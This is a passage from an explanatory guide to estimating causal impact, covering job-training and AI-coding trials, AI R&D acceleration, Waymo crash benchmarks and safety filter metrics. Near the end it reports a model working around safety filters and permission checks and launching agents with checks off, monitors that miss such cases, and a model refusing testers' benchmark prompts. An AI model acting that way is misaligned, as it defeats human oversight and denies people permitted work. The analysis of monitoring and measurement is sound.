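Randomizing teams would give the right answer here, and randomizing sites makes sense when a treatment changes how a whole school or office works. Larger units usually make the estimate less precise, because there are fewer of them and the people within each tend to resemble one another. The best choice is usually the smallest unit that contains most of the spillovers.

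### What the comparison group gets

The counterfactual depends on what people can do without the treatment. People assigned to the control group by the JTPA lottery could not enter JTPA for 18 months, but they could get training elsewhere, so the experiment measured what the program added to their other options.

The comparison should match the decision. A company that has no AI tools needs a comparison with no AI. A company deciding whether to upgrade needs to compare the new model with its current one, and the gain may be much smaller than the gain over no AI. If most users already have a feature, the company can withhold it from a randomly chosen share of users or tasks, called a holdout.

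### Which outcome to measure, and when

A randomized trial needs an outcome that means the same thing in both groups. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier field studies of AI coding tools found increases of 14 to 51 percent in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests. AI can raise these counts without getting more work done, because it may write longer code and developers may split one change into several. In the paper's trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, yet they finished more slowly.

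A safer method is to describe each task before the lottery and measure how long each group takes to reach the same endpoint. The evaluator should also set the measurement date in advance. An early measurement misses errors that surface later, but more participants drop out before a late one. In the JTPA experiment, 83 percent of people answered the first follow-up survey and 77 percent the second. Heckman and colleagues report that these rates differed little between the treatment and control groups. That makes the losses less worrying, because missing answers do the most harm when the treatment affects who responds.

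### How many cases

For two groups of equal size, a common rule of thumb is

cases per group = 16 × (σ / δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. A trial of this size has about an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant result, at the 5 percent level, if the true effect is δ.

Task times are very uneven, so analysts usually work with their logarithms. The margin of error in Becker and colleagues' trial implies a σ of about 0.6 after adjustment for expected difficulty. A time saving of 10 percent is a change of 0.105 in the logarithm, so detecting it takes

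16 × (0.6 / 0.105)² ≈ 520 tasks per group,

or 1,040 in all. A saving of 20 percent would take only about 230.

The trial would need many more developers if the lottery assigned developers instead of tasks. With 15 tasks per developer and a correlation of 0.2 between the times of one developer's tasks, the evaluator must multiply the sample size by 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8. This would raise the number of developers from about 70 to about 260.

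### METR's first developer trial

Becker and colleagues ran their trial for METR between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

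The 246 tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from +2 to +39 percent. The developers had forecast that AI would shorten their completion time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had shortened it by 20 percent. Economists had predicted a 39 percent reduction, and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

The developers' forecasts were wrong about AI's effect but still useful. The raw gap between the two groups was 34 percent, partly because the AI group had, by chance, received somewhat harder tasks. Because developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, the researchers could use them to correct for the difference in difficulty.

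Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects that the trial violates the assumption that one task's treatment doesn't affect the others. The objection is reasonable because developers chose the order of their tasks and sometimes worked on several at once, but it doesn't establish whether the estimate is too high or too low.

A larger limitation is that the trial had only 16 developers, all experts on the code they were changing. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates how much the result might change if other researchers ran similar trials. If effects differed between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, 95 percent of the results would fall between −55 and +193 percent. A similar trial elsewhere could therefore have found a large speed-up with the same AI models.

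Other evidence suggests that the result depends on who takes part. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. AI raised productivity by 26 percent on average, but the gain was concentrated among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing, which is closer to METR's finding.

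### How selection returned in the second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the trial gave an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
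|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speed-up, but neither rules out a small slowdown. They probably also understate the speed-up, because the people who expected the most from AI avoided the experiment. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made slow tasks without AI even less attractive.

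Suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts 30 of them to 4 hours and the other 70 to 9.6 hours, an overall saving of about 21 percent. If developers keep the first 30 out of the trial, it will find a saving of 4 percent. That is correct for the tasks that were randomized, but the evaluator wanted to know the saving across all 100.

Dropping tasks after the coin flip is more damaging, because the two groups are no longer comparable. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. Suppose nine of the ten tasks assigned to the group without AI take 5 hours and the tenth takes 20, for an average of 6.5 hours. If ten similar tasks average 5 hours with AI, then AI reduces the average time by 23 percent. But if the developer abandons the 20-hour task, the average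 without AI also falls to 5 hours, and AI appears to save no time. An evaluator can reduce this problem by counting how many of its assigned tasks each group has finished by a fixed date.

Some developers also had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. Others said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, so tasks that took the same time didn't always produce equally good work.

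METR (2026) thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the data, found a time saving of 6 percent overall. The saving was 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. Developers were withholding tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot, so this difference supports METR's view that its estimates are too low. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest speed-ups in the data, which raised the estimate to 20 percent. However, TFD chose assumptions that favored a large speed-up, and no calculation can establish how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks.

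The results for the returning developers are still informative. If the +19 and −18 percent estimates were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time. The selection METR describes would have made a speed-up look smaller, so it is unlikely to explain the one observed, although the ten developers who returned may have differed from the six who didn't. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

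### METR's redesigns and later results

METR proposed six ways forward, three of which keep a randomized comparison. The simplest is a shorter, more intensive trial with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI. This would probably help, but it becomes more expensive as AI improves and working without it becomes more tedious.

Another option is to randomly assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI may refuse to join the trial. The trial would also need many more developers, as the sample-size calculation showed.

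The last randomized option is to give everyone the same fixed task, so nobody can withhold the tasks AI does best. But the result is useful only to the extent that the task is typical of real work. To avoid this weakness, METR's original trial let developers bring their own tasks.

METR also proposed observing how developers use AI, surveying them, and testing agents working alone, but none of these methods includes a comparison group without AI. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI judge read 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members and estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The implied time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures depend on the judge's estimates of the time needed without AI, which a randomized trial would have measured.

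METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median speed-up of threefold. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4-fold and twofold depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things that would have taken a long time but don't matter much, such as an interactive display of their data. METR has reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

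METR has since tried the fixed-task design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), which randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which trains an AI model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

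This design avoids several of the earlier problems. Nobody has to work without AI, nobody chooses the task, and the time an agent runs in the background matters less because the study counts active human time. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* recommends the same kind of comparison between successive generations of models.

But the 1.8 figure measures what Fable 5 adds to Opus 4.6, not how much either model adds to a person working alone. Multiplying such figures across generations to get a total would require the same speed-up on the same kinds of work each time, but people change what they work on when a new model arrives. A program's running time is also unusually easy to measure and improve step by step, so the pilot is weak evidence about research tasks with no clear score.

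### When people don't take the treatment

Of the men who won a place in JTPA by lottery, 41 percent never enrolled. Comparing only the enrolled men with the control group could misstate the impact of training, because staff and applicants both influenced who enrolled. The men who enrolled might have earned more or less than the others even without training.

The JTPA researchers instead divided the average gain of everyone who won a place by the share who enrolled. If winners earned $590 more on average, the gain per enrolled man would be

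$590 / 0.59 = $1,000.

Economists call this the Wald estimator. A government deciding whether to offer more places under the same conditions needs the $590 figure, because some people will always fail to turn up. The $1,000 figure measures the effect of the training itself, but only for the kind of men who enroll when offered a place.

The calculation assumes that winning a place had no effect on men who didn't enroll. That may not have been quite true in JTPA, because some centers helped people look for work before enrolling them. If this help raised the earnings of each man who didn't enroll by $100, those gains would account for 0.41 × $100 = $41 of the $590 average. The gain per enrolled man would then be ($590 − $41) / 0.59, or about $930.

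If some members of the control group also get the treatment, the evaluator divides the measured effect by the difference between the two groups' rates of use. In METR's first trial, recordings showed that developers used AI on about 84 percent of the tasks where it was allowed, and METR found three cases of forbidden use in 54 recordings, or about 6 percent. Dividing the 19 percent slowdown by the difference of 0.78 gives a slowdown of roughly 24 percent on tasks where random assignment changed whether the developer used AI. Non-compliance therefore made the slowdown look slightly smaller than it was.

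### Why access and use don't reveal impact

Companies that sell AI tutors can easily count how many students have access and how often they log in, but these counts are weak evidence of learning. Suppose three schools of the same size each run a randomized trial that gives half the students access to an AI tutor. The figures are invented.

| School | Share of students with access who use the tutor | Effect of access on test scores, in standard deviations |
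|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | +0.20 |
| B | 10% | +0.01 |
| C | 80% | −0.20 |

At school A, teachers lead the sessions, and students try each problem before they ask the tutor for help. At school C, students let the tutor do their homework and then struggle on the test.

A count of licenses would make the three schools look equally successful. Usage records would reveal the problem at school B, but not the difference between A and C, or whether B's students would learn more if they used the tutor more often. A student who asks a tutor for every answer generates more activity than one who asks for a single hint, but may well learn less.

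The trials wouldn't rank the tutors either if each school had a different one, because schools also differ in how they use them. The measured impact depends on the comparison group too. If a tutor comes with practice exercises, comparing it with no software measures the combined effect of the tutor and the exercises, so measuring what the tutor itself adds requires a comparison group that gets the exercises alone.

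Correcting for non-compliance also gives us little information about what regular use would do at school B. Suppose the school's estimate of 0.01 has a standard error of 0.025. Dividing by 0.1, the share of students who used the tutor, gives an effect of 0.10 per user, but it also raises the standard error to 0.25. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about −0.39 to +0.59, which includes both a gain like school A's and a loss like school C's. To measure the effect of regular use, the next trial would have to get more students to use the tutor, for example by having teachers lead the sessions.

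## Estimate impact when nothing was randomized

Often nobody assigns the treatment at random. A company gives a tool to its staff as fast as it can train them, or a city allows driverless cars on its streets, and someone asks only later how much difference it made. The evaluator then has to estimate the counterfactual from people who don't have the treatment yet, from past data, or from outsiders doing similar work.

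| Design | Source of the counterfactual | Assumption that can fail | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | People still waiting for the treatment | Both groups would have changed equally without it | Compare their changes before anyone had it |
| Projected trend | The same group's past | The old trend would have continued | Try other dates and trend shapes, and look for other causes |
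| External benchmark | Outsiders doing similar work | The cases are alike and both sides count outcomes the same way | Recalculate with other benchmarks |

### Staggered rollouts

Suppose a support center gives team A an AI assistant in March, while team B has to wait until June. Between February and April, A goes from 2.0 resolved issues an hour to 2.5, and B goes from 2.2 to 2.3. The difference-in-differences estimate is

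(2.5 − 2.0) − (2.3 − 2.2) = 0.4 issues an hour.

Subtracting each team's starting level removes any lasting difference between the teams, including unrecorded differences that regression adjustment can't remove. Subtracting B's change removes anything that affected both teams, such as a run of easy questions.

The estimate is wrong if, without the assistant, A would have changed by a different amount from B. Perhaps A normally resolves 2.2 issues an hour, and its manager asked for the assistant after a bad February. Then half of the 0.4 is a recovery that would have happened without AI. Records from December and January would show the dip, so the evaluator should compare the teams over several months before the rollout. If the teams changed by similar amounts in those months, the estimate is more credible, but it could still be wrong if something else changed for one team in March, such as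 the arrival of a better manager.

A less obvious mistake is to compare teams that get the assistant later with teams that already have it. Suppose team A gains 0.2 in its first month with the assistant and another 0.2 in its second. Team B gets the assistant in that second month and also gains 0.2, so the comparison would suggest the assistant had no effect on B. To avoid this, the evaluator should compare each team only with teams that are still waiting for the assistant.

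*Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, used a rollout of this kind to study 5,179 support agents at a large software company, where an AI assistant suggested replies during chats. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls it the most rigorous study of generative AI in customer service. Access to the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 14 percent on average, or 15 percent in the 2025 journal version. Novice and low-skilled agents gained 34 percent, while the most experienced and skilled gained little. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

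A later experiment at Alibaba supports the finding that weaker agents gain more. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) divides the company's customer-service agents into fifths by earlier performance. Using AI cut response times by about 12 percent in the lowest fifth but lengthened them by about 9 percent in the highest. By one measure, though not another, customers of the highest fifth were also 3.5 percentage points more likely to come back with the same problem. A company that gave the assistant only to its best agents could therefore have ended up worse off, even though the average effect in the software company was large.

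### Anthropic's pace against its own past

A rollout provides a comparison group only while some people are waiting for access. At an AI company where everyone already uses AI, an evaluator can still check whether progress has become faster than its earlier trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with unusual access to internal company data.

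Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. It uses an item-response model to combine many benchmark results into one score. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

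*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports a recent slope of about 29 points a year, so the earlier slope must have been about 15. Anthropic's models therefore gained about 14 points a year more than they would have on the earlier trend.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of analysis method. Under other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

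The estimate also depends on the shape assumed for the trend. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI fits several shapes, including a straight line, a line with one break, and an exponential curve. For Anthropic, the main alternative is that progress jumped once, when it introduced its larger Mythos models, and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could support that account, but not the data that include the unreleased models METR saw. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit. But a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace fits quite well, and would imply slower progress from here than a ratio of 1.9.

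So Anthropic's measured progress has probably accelerated, but the size of the acceleration is much less certain. It is also unclear how far benchmark gains carry over to work without clear answers. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the models already solve most of the tasks.

### What else could bend the trend

We can't tell from a faster trend alone what caused it. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI help, since 20 percent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.2. METR calls its 80 percent estimate substantially uncertain, and The Rundown AI points out that the assessment was not a controlled experiment.

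The obvious alternative is more computing power. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But researchers also need computing power to test ideas before the main training run, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more of it as AI made its researchers more productive. He uses a model in which

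pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

where labor includes work done by AI. Allowing for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

If labor and compute both double, the pace doubles too. Doubling labor alone would have raised it by 46 percent, and doubling compute alone by 37 percent. The remaining 17 points come only from doubling both, and dividing them between AI and compute requires an arbitrary rule.

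How to count the compute depends on the decision being made. If Anthropic bought the compute only because AI had made it more useful, then without AI it would also have had less compute, so the whole acceleration is AI's impact. A government considering a limit on research compute instead needs to know what would happen if AI help continued without that compute.

The cause could also be a training method. Large-scale reinforcement learning taught models to reason at length before they answer. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced such models. Agents at that time were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and it may have got the same benefit later. This is a serious objection because each company seems to have sped up only once. If better coding agents were the main cause,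 OpenAI should have sped up again when it got them. However, the data for individual companies are sparse.

*METR Time Horizons* adds that gains from scaling up reinforcement learning may last only as long as companies can keep scaling it so quickly. So a trend can steepen for a year or two and then return to its old slope.

Some of the early acceleration was almost certainly not due to AI. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic itself credited human research for the spring 2026 jump in capabilities, and METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. METR's 80 percent refers to the current pace, so it doesn't conflict with either statement.

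Another check is to calculate how much AI would have to help researchers to produce the measured effect. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, does this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. If labor and research compute matter equally, the pace of algorithmic improvement depends on the square root of labor, so labor must rise four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

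Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weak evidence, since developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time although it had slowed them down. If Anthropic did buy more research compute, its researchers needed less help from AI to produce the same acceleration.

METR may have stronger evidence, but the public can't see it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. It said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations," so it might not settle the question.

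METR has some independence from Anthropic. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it is a nonprofit funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic received during the period, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

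### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind examined the trend in its internal capability index in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up. The index had risen steadily, although AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of new code across Google had risen from 25 percent in October 2024 to 75 percent. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

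Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded different a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He did not claim that the process runs on its own, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

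Both statements may be true. Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, so Kavukcuoglu may have been describing gains that came too late for the October report. He also credited AI with a faster release schedule, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

AI can also contribute a lot to progress without changing the trend. Suppose a lab's index has been rising by 15 points a year, and harder research problems would have cut this to 10 without AI. If AI adds 5 points, the index keeps rising by 15, and anyone who projects the old trend will conclude that AI had no impact. The October report is therefore good evidence against a large acceleration at Google before that date, but weaker evidence that AI contributed little. Likewise, AI's impact at Anthropic could be larger than the acceleration there if progress would otherwise have slowed.

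Google is also a rough comparison group for Anthropic. AI wrote most of the code at both companies, but only Anthropic reported a clear acceleration, so widespread AI coding can't be enough to produce one. Anthropic may have had stronger agents or used them better, or something other than AI may explain the difference. The two results are hard to compare more closely because each company uses its own index.

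### Waymo's cars against human drivers

A driverless taxi service has no pre-treatment record, so researchers compare it with human drivers. Waymo, which runs the largest such service in the United States, has published many of these comparisons.

The first step is to compare driverless cars with people driving on the same kinds of roads. Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million on city streets, and drive the same number of miles on each. Their average is 2.5 crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet that stays on city streets and crashes three times per million miles looks 20 percent worse than the human average, although it is 25 percent better than people on the same streets. The comparison should also match city and neighborhood, for the same reason.

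Another problem is that human and driverless crashes are reported differently. Driverless car companies must report many minor collisions to the federal government, while human drivers often settle theirs without calling the police. Suppose police records show two injury crashes per million miles for humans, but a third of such crashes are never reported to the police. The true human rate is then three. A driverless fleet with 0.6 per million miles has 70 percent fewer injury crashes than humans before the correction and 80 percent fewer after it. Since the correction favors Waymo, overestimating the share of unreported crashes would make its cars look safer than they are.

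*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (a 2026 paper on insurance for driverless cars) summarizes the main studies. One, by Kusano and colleagues (2024), covered 7.1 million miles and corrected for vehicle type, road type and underreporting. A later study used insurance claims and a human benchmark for the same zip codes.

| Miles driven by Waymo | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers |
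|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% |
| 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% |

Claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police, so they are a useful check on the crash data. But they measure a narrower outcome, mainly crashes for which someone else holds the driver or company liable. The claims study also compared Waymo with recent human-driven vehicles that have modern safety features. The reductions hardly changed, at 86 and 90 percent, so newer cars explain little of the advantage.

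With data from 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues (2025) could separate eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes fell by 96 percent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) checks this pattern without mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. If all injury crashes fall by 80 percent and intersection crashes by 96 percent, intersections should make up a smaller share of the crashes that remain. For example, if human drivers had 100 injury crashes, 30 of them at intersections, the driverless fleet would have 20 over the same distance, with about 1.2 at intersections, or 6 percent. The paper finds that the two methods give results in the same direction, even under different assumptions about which crashes the police would have recorded. This supports the breakdown by type, but the mix of crash types can't show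 the overall crash rate.

### How wrong the benchmark would have to be

An 80 percent reduction means the human rate is five times Waymo's, so the benchmark would have to be five times too high for the advantage to disappear. For the 55 percent reduction in police-reported crashes, it would have to be 2.2 times too high.

Errors of the smaller size do occur. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco. Human ride-hail drivers had 15.5 to 50.5 crashes per million miles, depending on the dataset, a factor of more than three. Waymo had 14.1, which is 9 percent below the lowest human figure and 72 percent below the highest. It had driven only about a million miles, so its rate rested on roughly 14 crashes and was statistically indistinguishable from the lowest human figure. Waymo's former competitor Cruise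 had about 60, worse than every human figure, so such comparisons don't automatically favor driverless cars.

The injury results are harder to explain away because they are larger, they come from many more miles, and insurance claims point in the same direction. Waymo's cars are therefore probably involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on similar streets, although Waymo's own researchers wrote much of this work.

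Waymo's effect on deaths remains uncertain because deaths are rare. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that the rarer a type of crash is, the more miles a comparison needs. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. US drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles. At a rate of exactly one, human drivers would average two deaths in 200 million miles, and they would have none about 14 percent of the time by chance. Even if Waymo's cars had gone that distance without a death, this would not have established that they prevent deaths.

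The average human driver may also be the wrong standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says the company looks for a benchmark closer to a normal safe driver. A city that wants fewer injuries can reasonably use the average, because the cars might replace some drunk drivers. A careful, sober driver choosing between driving and taking a robotaxi should expect a smaller benefit.

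Waymo also chooses where and when its cars run. The results come mainly from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and may not hold on icy roads or at freeway speeds.

Finally, the reduction in crashes per mile can overstate the reduction per trip, because robotaxis also drive empty miles. Suppose a robotaxi drives three miles to pick someone up for a five-mile trip. If it has 80 percent fewer crashes per mile than the passenger would have when driving, it has only 68 percent fewer per trip, because it covers eight miles instead of five. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus that was running anyway, the robotaxi adds eight miles of traffic and a small risk of a crash.

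## Measure what a safety intervention changes

A safety intervention is any training method, filter, rule or delay meant to reduce harm. Its impact is the harm with it minus the harm without it, so a negative impact means it reduced harm. Waymo can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, but a company that adds a filter to its AI model usually has only a count of the filter's actions, such as blocked requests.

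### From 1,000 blocked requests to 4 attacks averted

Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests for help with hacking in a month. The figures are invented.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Blocked requests | 1,000 |
| People who sent them | 400 |
| People who meant harm | 40 |
| People who would have carried out an attack if the model had answered | 10 |
| People whom the block stopped from carrying out an attack | 4 |

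There are fewer people than requests because many users reword a blocked request and try again. Thirty of the 40 who meant harm would have failed even with the model's help. Of the other 10, six got what they needed from another tool or found a wording that the filter missed. There would have been 10 attacks without the filter and there were 6 with it, so its impact was 6 − 10 = −4. As a formula,

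harms averted = people blocked × share who mean harm × share of those who would succeed with an answer × share of those whom the block stops,

which here is 400 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 4.

Because the shares are multiplied, errors in them compound. If all three were half as large, the filter would prevent one attack every two months. A company can estimate the first share by having experts read a sample of blocked requests, and the second by testing how much the model helps people with a harmless task of similar difficulty. The third is the hardest to estimate because the company's records don't show what people do after they switch to another tool.

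The formula leaves out people who never tried because they expected to be blocked, so the filter may avert more than 4 attacks. It also leaves out the 360 people who meant no harm, some of whom may have been checking their own systems for weaknesses. If one of them gave up and left a weakness that an attacker later exploited, the filter averted a net 3 attacks instead of 4.

A user whose request is blocked may still get a response from another model. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions: Claude Mythos, for approved organizations, and Claude Fable, which has stricter filters and is available to everyone. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that when Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model responds instead. The impact of the block is then the harm Fable's answer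 would have made possible minus the harm the older model's response makes possible.

### What the published counts depend on

In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60 percent for cybersecurity and 40 percent for biology. These decreases could be good or bad.

| | Old filter | New filter, fewer false alarms | New filter, weaker protection |
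|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 910 | 360 | 410 |
| All blocks | 1,000 | 450 | 450 |

Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, as in the middle column, but the number of blocks would be the same in the last column. The number could also fall because users sent different requests. To find out, a company can run both filters on the same saved requests and have experts label those where the filters disagree. This comparison can't show what the users would have done next.

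Many blocked requests are harmless. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers who could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. It did so every time on the ProgramBench benchmark. Counts of banned accounts are also hard to interpret, because one person can open twenty accounts. A company that hires more investigators will also ban more people even if misuse hasn't changed.

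The number of reported incidents depends on how often a model is put in situations where one could happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that cybersecurity tests are run many thousands of times and are unusually likely to produce misbehavior because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles. If one run in 5,000 leads to an incident, a company that does 10,000 runs should expect 2 incidents and one that does 50,000 should expect 10, even with the same model. Anthropic now runs these tests by default in a sealed environment with no internet access. If incidents fall as a result, the safeguard has worked, but the model may be just as inclined to misbehave as before.

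Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.1 gives a rate instead of a count. Internal monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks and, very rarely, starting other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic reports that this happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single responses from the model). The rate is reassuring, but an agent may need hundreds of completions for one task. If cases occurred independently at 0.01 percent per completion, about 2 percent of tasks with 200 completions would include at least one case.

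The rate also covers only what the monitors caught. If they catch one case in ten, the true rate is ten times the reported one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. A company could therefore report less misbehavior each year while the true amount stayed the same or grew.

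### Safety scores that rise with capability

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems by giving every model the same test. But a model may score higher on a safety benchmark only because it is more capable, in which case it would have done so without any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed how common this is. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

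They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and put every benchmark on the same scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. That sum accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between capability and each safety benchmark.

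| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on overseeing AI | +0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | +0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
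| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlated more strongly with general capability than capability benchmarks usually did with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Chatbot Arena, which they counted as a test of alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.62 with general capability.

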